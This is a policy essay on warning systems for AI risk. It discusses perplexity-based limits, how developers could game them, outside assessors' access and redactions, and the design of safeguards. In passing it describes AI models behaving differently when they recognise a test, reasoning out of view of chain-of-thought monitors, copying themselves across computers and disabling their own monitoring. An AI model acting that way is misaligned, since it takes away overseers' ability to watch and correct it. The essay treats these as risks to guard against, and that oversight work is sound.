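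Incomplete coverage is another weakness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from agents that developers use internally, which outsiders would otherwise hardly see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese developer did. The IMF similarly assessed emerging economies and left out rich ones, but the countries it covered were at least the ones that had recently had crises. An AI assessment that relies on volunteers will tend to cover the developers that mind scrutiny least.

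Laws can have the same blind spot. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that AI improves mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were already finding other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. A rule that applies only above a certain scale of pretraining would miss those gains.

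### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI proposed an indicator that could become a target. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage it has never seen and gives a probability to each possible next word fragment. If it gave the fragments that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

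loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments each time.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks models could conceivably reach it as early as 2027. He proposed that developers agree on limits and cross the first only when their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone.

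A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability and requiring safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

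*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) acknowledges that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while models have outgrown many benchmarks. A limit based on perplexity may also be better than one based on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural measure on which to base limits.

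But it is hard to say where a limit should be. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at each level of perplexity. People matched the levels to the abilities afterwards, as Trehan did with two old indicators and the 2008 crisis. The method's first test will be whether the range of 0.68 to 0.70 brings the abilities that Pachocki expects.

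Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw three problems with using the loss as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. It is also easy to game. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

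The figures support his first objection. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's models with their loss and their score on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models learned to reason through long problems in that time. Anyone monitoring only the loss would have missed this improvement. Davis and Karim's decision tree was falsely reassuring in a similar way about American banks before the 2008 crisis.

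Gaming the measure could be easier than gaming an ordinary benchmark. Developers usually want a high score, which takes some skill to fake, but a developer close to a limit would want its model to look less capable than it is. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that how a developer organises training or formats the test can change the figure. For example, a developer might move its most useful data from pretraining to a later stage, which would keep the loss above the limit while leaving the finished product just as capable. German banks similarly lowered their estimates of risk when those estimates set their capital requirements.

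Developers could also obey the limit honestly and put their effort elsewhere, the kind of response the Lucas critique describes. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a year-long limit would delay progress by about six months, with a range of three to eight.

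Even this may be too optimistic. Ivanov's data come from a period without a limit, when developers could improve their models in either way. Under a limit, they would have more reason to invest in reinforcement learning, so the 52% would probably rise. Ivanov doubts that his result would hold under a limit.

The figures are also hard to check. Each company measures the loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 may not mean the same thing at OpenAI as at Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks this matters little at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company is informative. An enforceable limit would need more than that. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has little held-out text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its published curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

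No limit exists yet, so nobody has had a reason to manipulate the measure. The objections are predictions, based partly on what lenders and banks did in similar situations. They are a strong argument against using perplexity as the only limit, but a weak one against publishing it. A sharp fall in the loss would still be a useful warning even if a small fall means little.

### Who hears the warning?

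Raghuram Rajan was free to warn about financial innovation in 2005, but nobody at the IMF had to respond. Outside assessors of AI need access to the evidence and the right to publish what they find, but these may not be enough if nobody has to respond to their findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given their assessors different terms, which they announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

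| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, with the widest access; others include SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require limited redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

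EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports that the METR staff at Anthropic have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Wide access makes it easier to follow an unexpected clue. OpenAI's four assessors bring a greater range of skills, and one may notice what another misses. But if each sees only its agreed part, they could repeat the IMF's experience, in which one department understood the mortgage market and others wrote the headlines. Publication delays also matter more in AI than in most fields, because at the current rate, time horizons would grow by almost 80% in three months.

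Even if a company cannot veto an assessor's conclusions, it can limit what outsiders can check by redacting the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the assessors could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing a better training method could increase the danger METR is assessing, but it means outsiders must take much of the reasoning on trust.

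METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Before 2008, by contrast, officials in IMF member countries who read a reassuring summary had no sign that a more worrying background paper existed.

Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough to be trusted. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. It acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

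METR's behaviour since then partly rebuts the charge. In November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and disclosed that the company had withheld evidence, which an assessor that only wanted to please its host would not have done. Gyges's argument about authority remains strong, because METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. But authority doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed, since the Federal Reserve had legal powers over Silicon Valley Bank and still did not make the bank fix its problems in time.

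Assessors may also face more pressure when they conclude that a profitable model is too dangerous to use. So far METR has mostly agreed that the risk from the models it reviewed was low, and a company loses little by publishing that.

### What makes AI easier or harder to monitor than banks

An AI tester can give the same model a task a thousand times, change one detail and try again, but an IMF economist can't rerun Thailand's economy to see how often it collapses. Testers can also attack the safeguards directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could fix these before anyone exploited them, whereas banks often discover their weaknesses during a crisis.

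AI developers can also stop work on a model, whereas no central bank can halt a credit boom on a given day, because millions of borrowers and lenders are involved. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position. A warning about AI is also less likely to fulfil itself than a warning about a financial crisis, because calling a model dangerous does not make it more dangerous. The exception is that a published warning about a powerful new ability might encourage rivals to copy it.

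The speed of AI development makes monitoring much harder. The credit gap gave about six years' notice of the American crisis. METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and at the current rate, time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) would have grown by about 60% in those eleven weeks. An annual review might describe a model that the developer had already replaced.

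The tools for monitoring AI may also be getting worse. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are better at controlling their reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. A bank's accounts can mislead a supervisor, but they do not become harder to read every few months. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

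Finally, governments have ways to limit the damage after a banking crisis starts, such as guaranteeing deposits and taking over failed banks. The equivalent for an AI system that had copied itself to thousands of computers is less clear. The developer's power to stop helps only if people use it in time.

### Designing a better warning system

Developers could decide in advance what they will do when an indicator crosses its threshold. The IMF's lists of risks before 2008 had little effect partly because nobody had said what to do in response. A developer might promise, for instance, that if an assessor finds that a threshold has plausibly been crossed, the developer will reply publicly within 30 days and will not train a larger model until it has added certain safeguards.

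The objection to a fixed consequence is that it makes the indicator a target. If a figure of 2.0 would halt a project and 1.97 would not, everyone involved will want to find 1.97. A gradual response would weaken this incentive, as it does in the Basel Committee's guide for the countercyclical buffer. Safeguards could start to tighten at a speed-up of 1.5 and reach full strength at 2.5, so that a small change in the estimate would have little effect. Commitments also need a date for revision, because rules that are too hard to update can fail, as Fannie Mae's stress test did. The developer should not be able to revise its commitments alone just after crossing a threshold.

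Using several indicators would make it harder to satisfy the rules by improving only one. Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If developers had used this combination in 2024, the first measure would have shown the rise in ability from GPT-4o to o1, even though the loss did not change.

The drawback is that somebody has to decide how many signals count as a warning. Suppose five independent indicators each flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The table shows three possible rules.

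| Signals needed for a warning | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | More than 99% | 41% |
| Three | 94% | 0.9% |
| Five | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring three signals looks excellent only because the indicators in the example are independent. Real indicators often share benchmarks and assumptions, so they tend to fail together. Adding a fifth coding test to four others would help much less than a different kind of evidence, such as incident reports or an attempt to defeat the safeguards.

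Testers could also keep some tests private, so that developers can't train models to pass them. But secrecy can also hide mistakes, which was American banks' complaint about the Federal Reserve's models, and OpenAI's unpublished code already shows how hard a private measure is to check. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method, the pass mark and some sample questions, and let an outside assessor keep the rest. The assessor would have to replace the questions regularly, because running them on a developer's computers may reveal them.

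A developer would learn more from conditional forecasts than from a single probability. An assessor could estimate the chance of a serious incident if the developer releases a model as planned, and the chance if it first restricts what the model's agents can do. Such forecasts are hard to check when the event is a catastrophe that has never happened, so assessors could start with smaller events whose outcomes will be known within months. For example, they might forecast that testers will get an agent to disable its own monitoring in at least one attempt in a hundred unless the developer removes the agent's access to the monitoring system. A poor record on small failures would be a reason to trust an assessor less, though a good record would not prove that the assessor can foresee large ones.

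Some safeguards do not depend on a forecast, like the capital buffer that British banks hold even in normal times. An AI developer could likewise limit agents' access to the internet, require a person to approve dangerous actions and keep a reliable way to shut a system down, whatever the latest tests show.

A permanent safeguard can be worth more than a better indicator. Suppose a warning system catches 60% of dangerous situations, and the response prevents 80% of the harm in those cases. The system then prevents 48% of the harm overall. A safeguard that halves the harm in every case prevents 50% without predicting anything. If the two work independently, together they prevent 74%.

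Permanent safeguards use resources even when there is no danger, and they can slow useful work. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Safeguards also do not completely remove the need for forecasts. A bank's buffer is sufficient only if losses do not exceed it, and a containment system built for today's agents may not hold the next generation. The developer still has to estimate how capable that generation will be, but a mistaken estimate does less harm when some protection is already in place.
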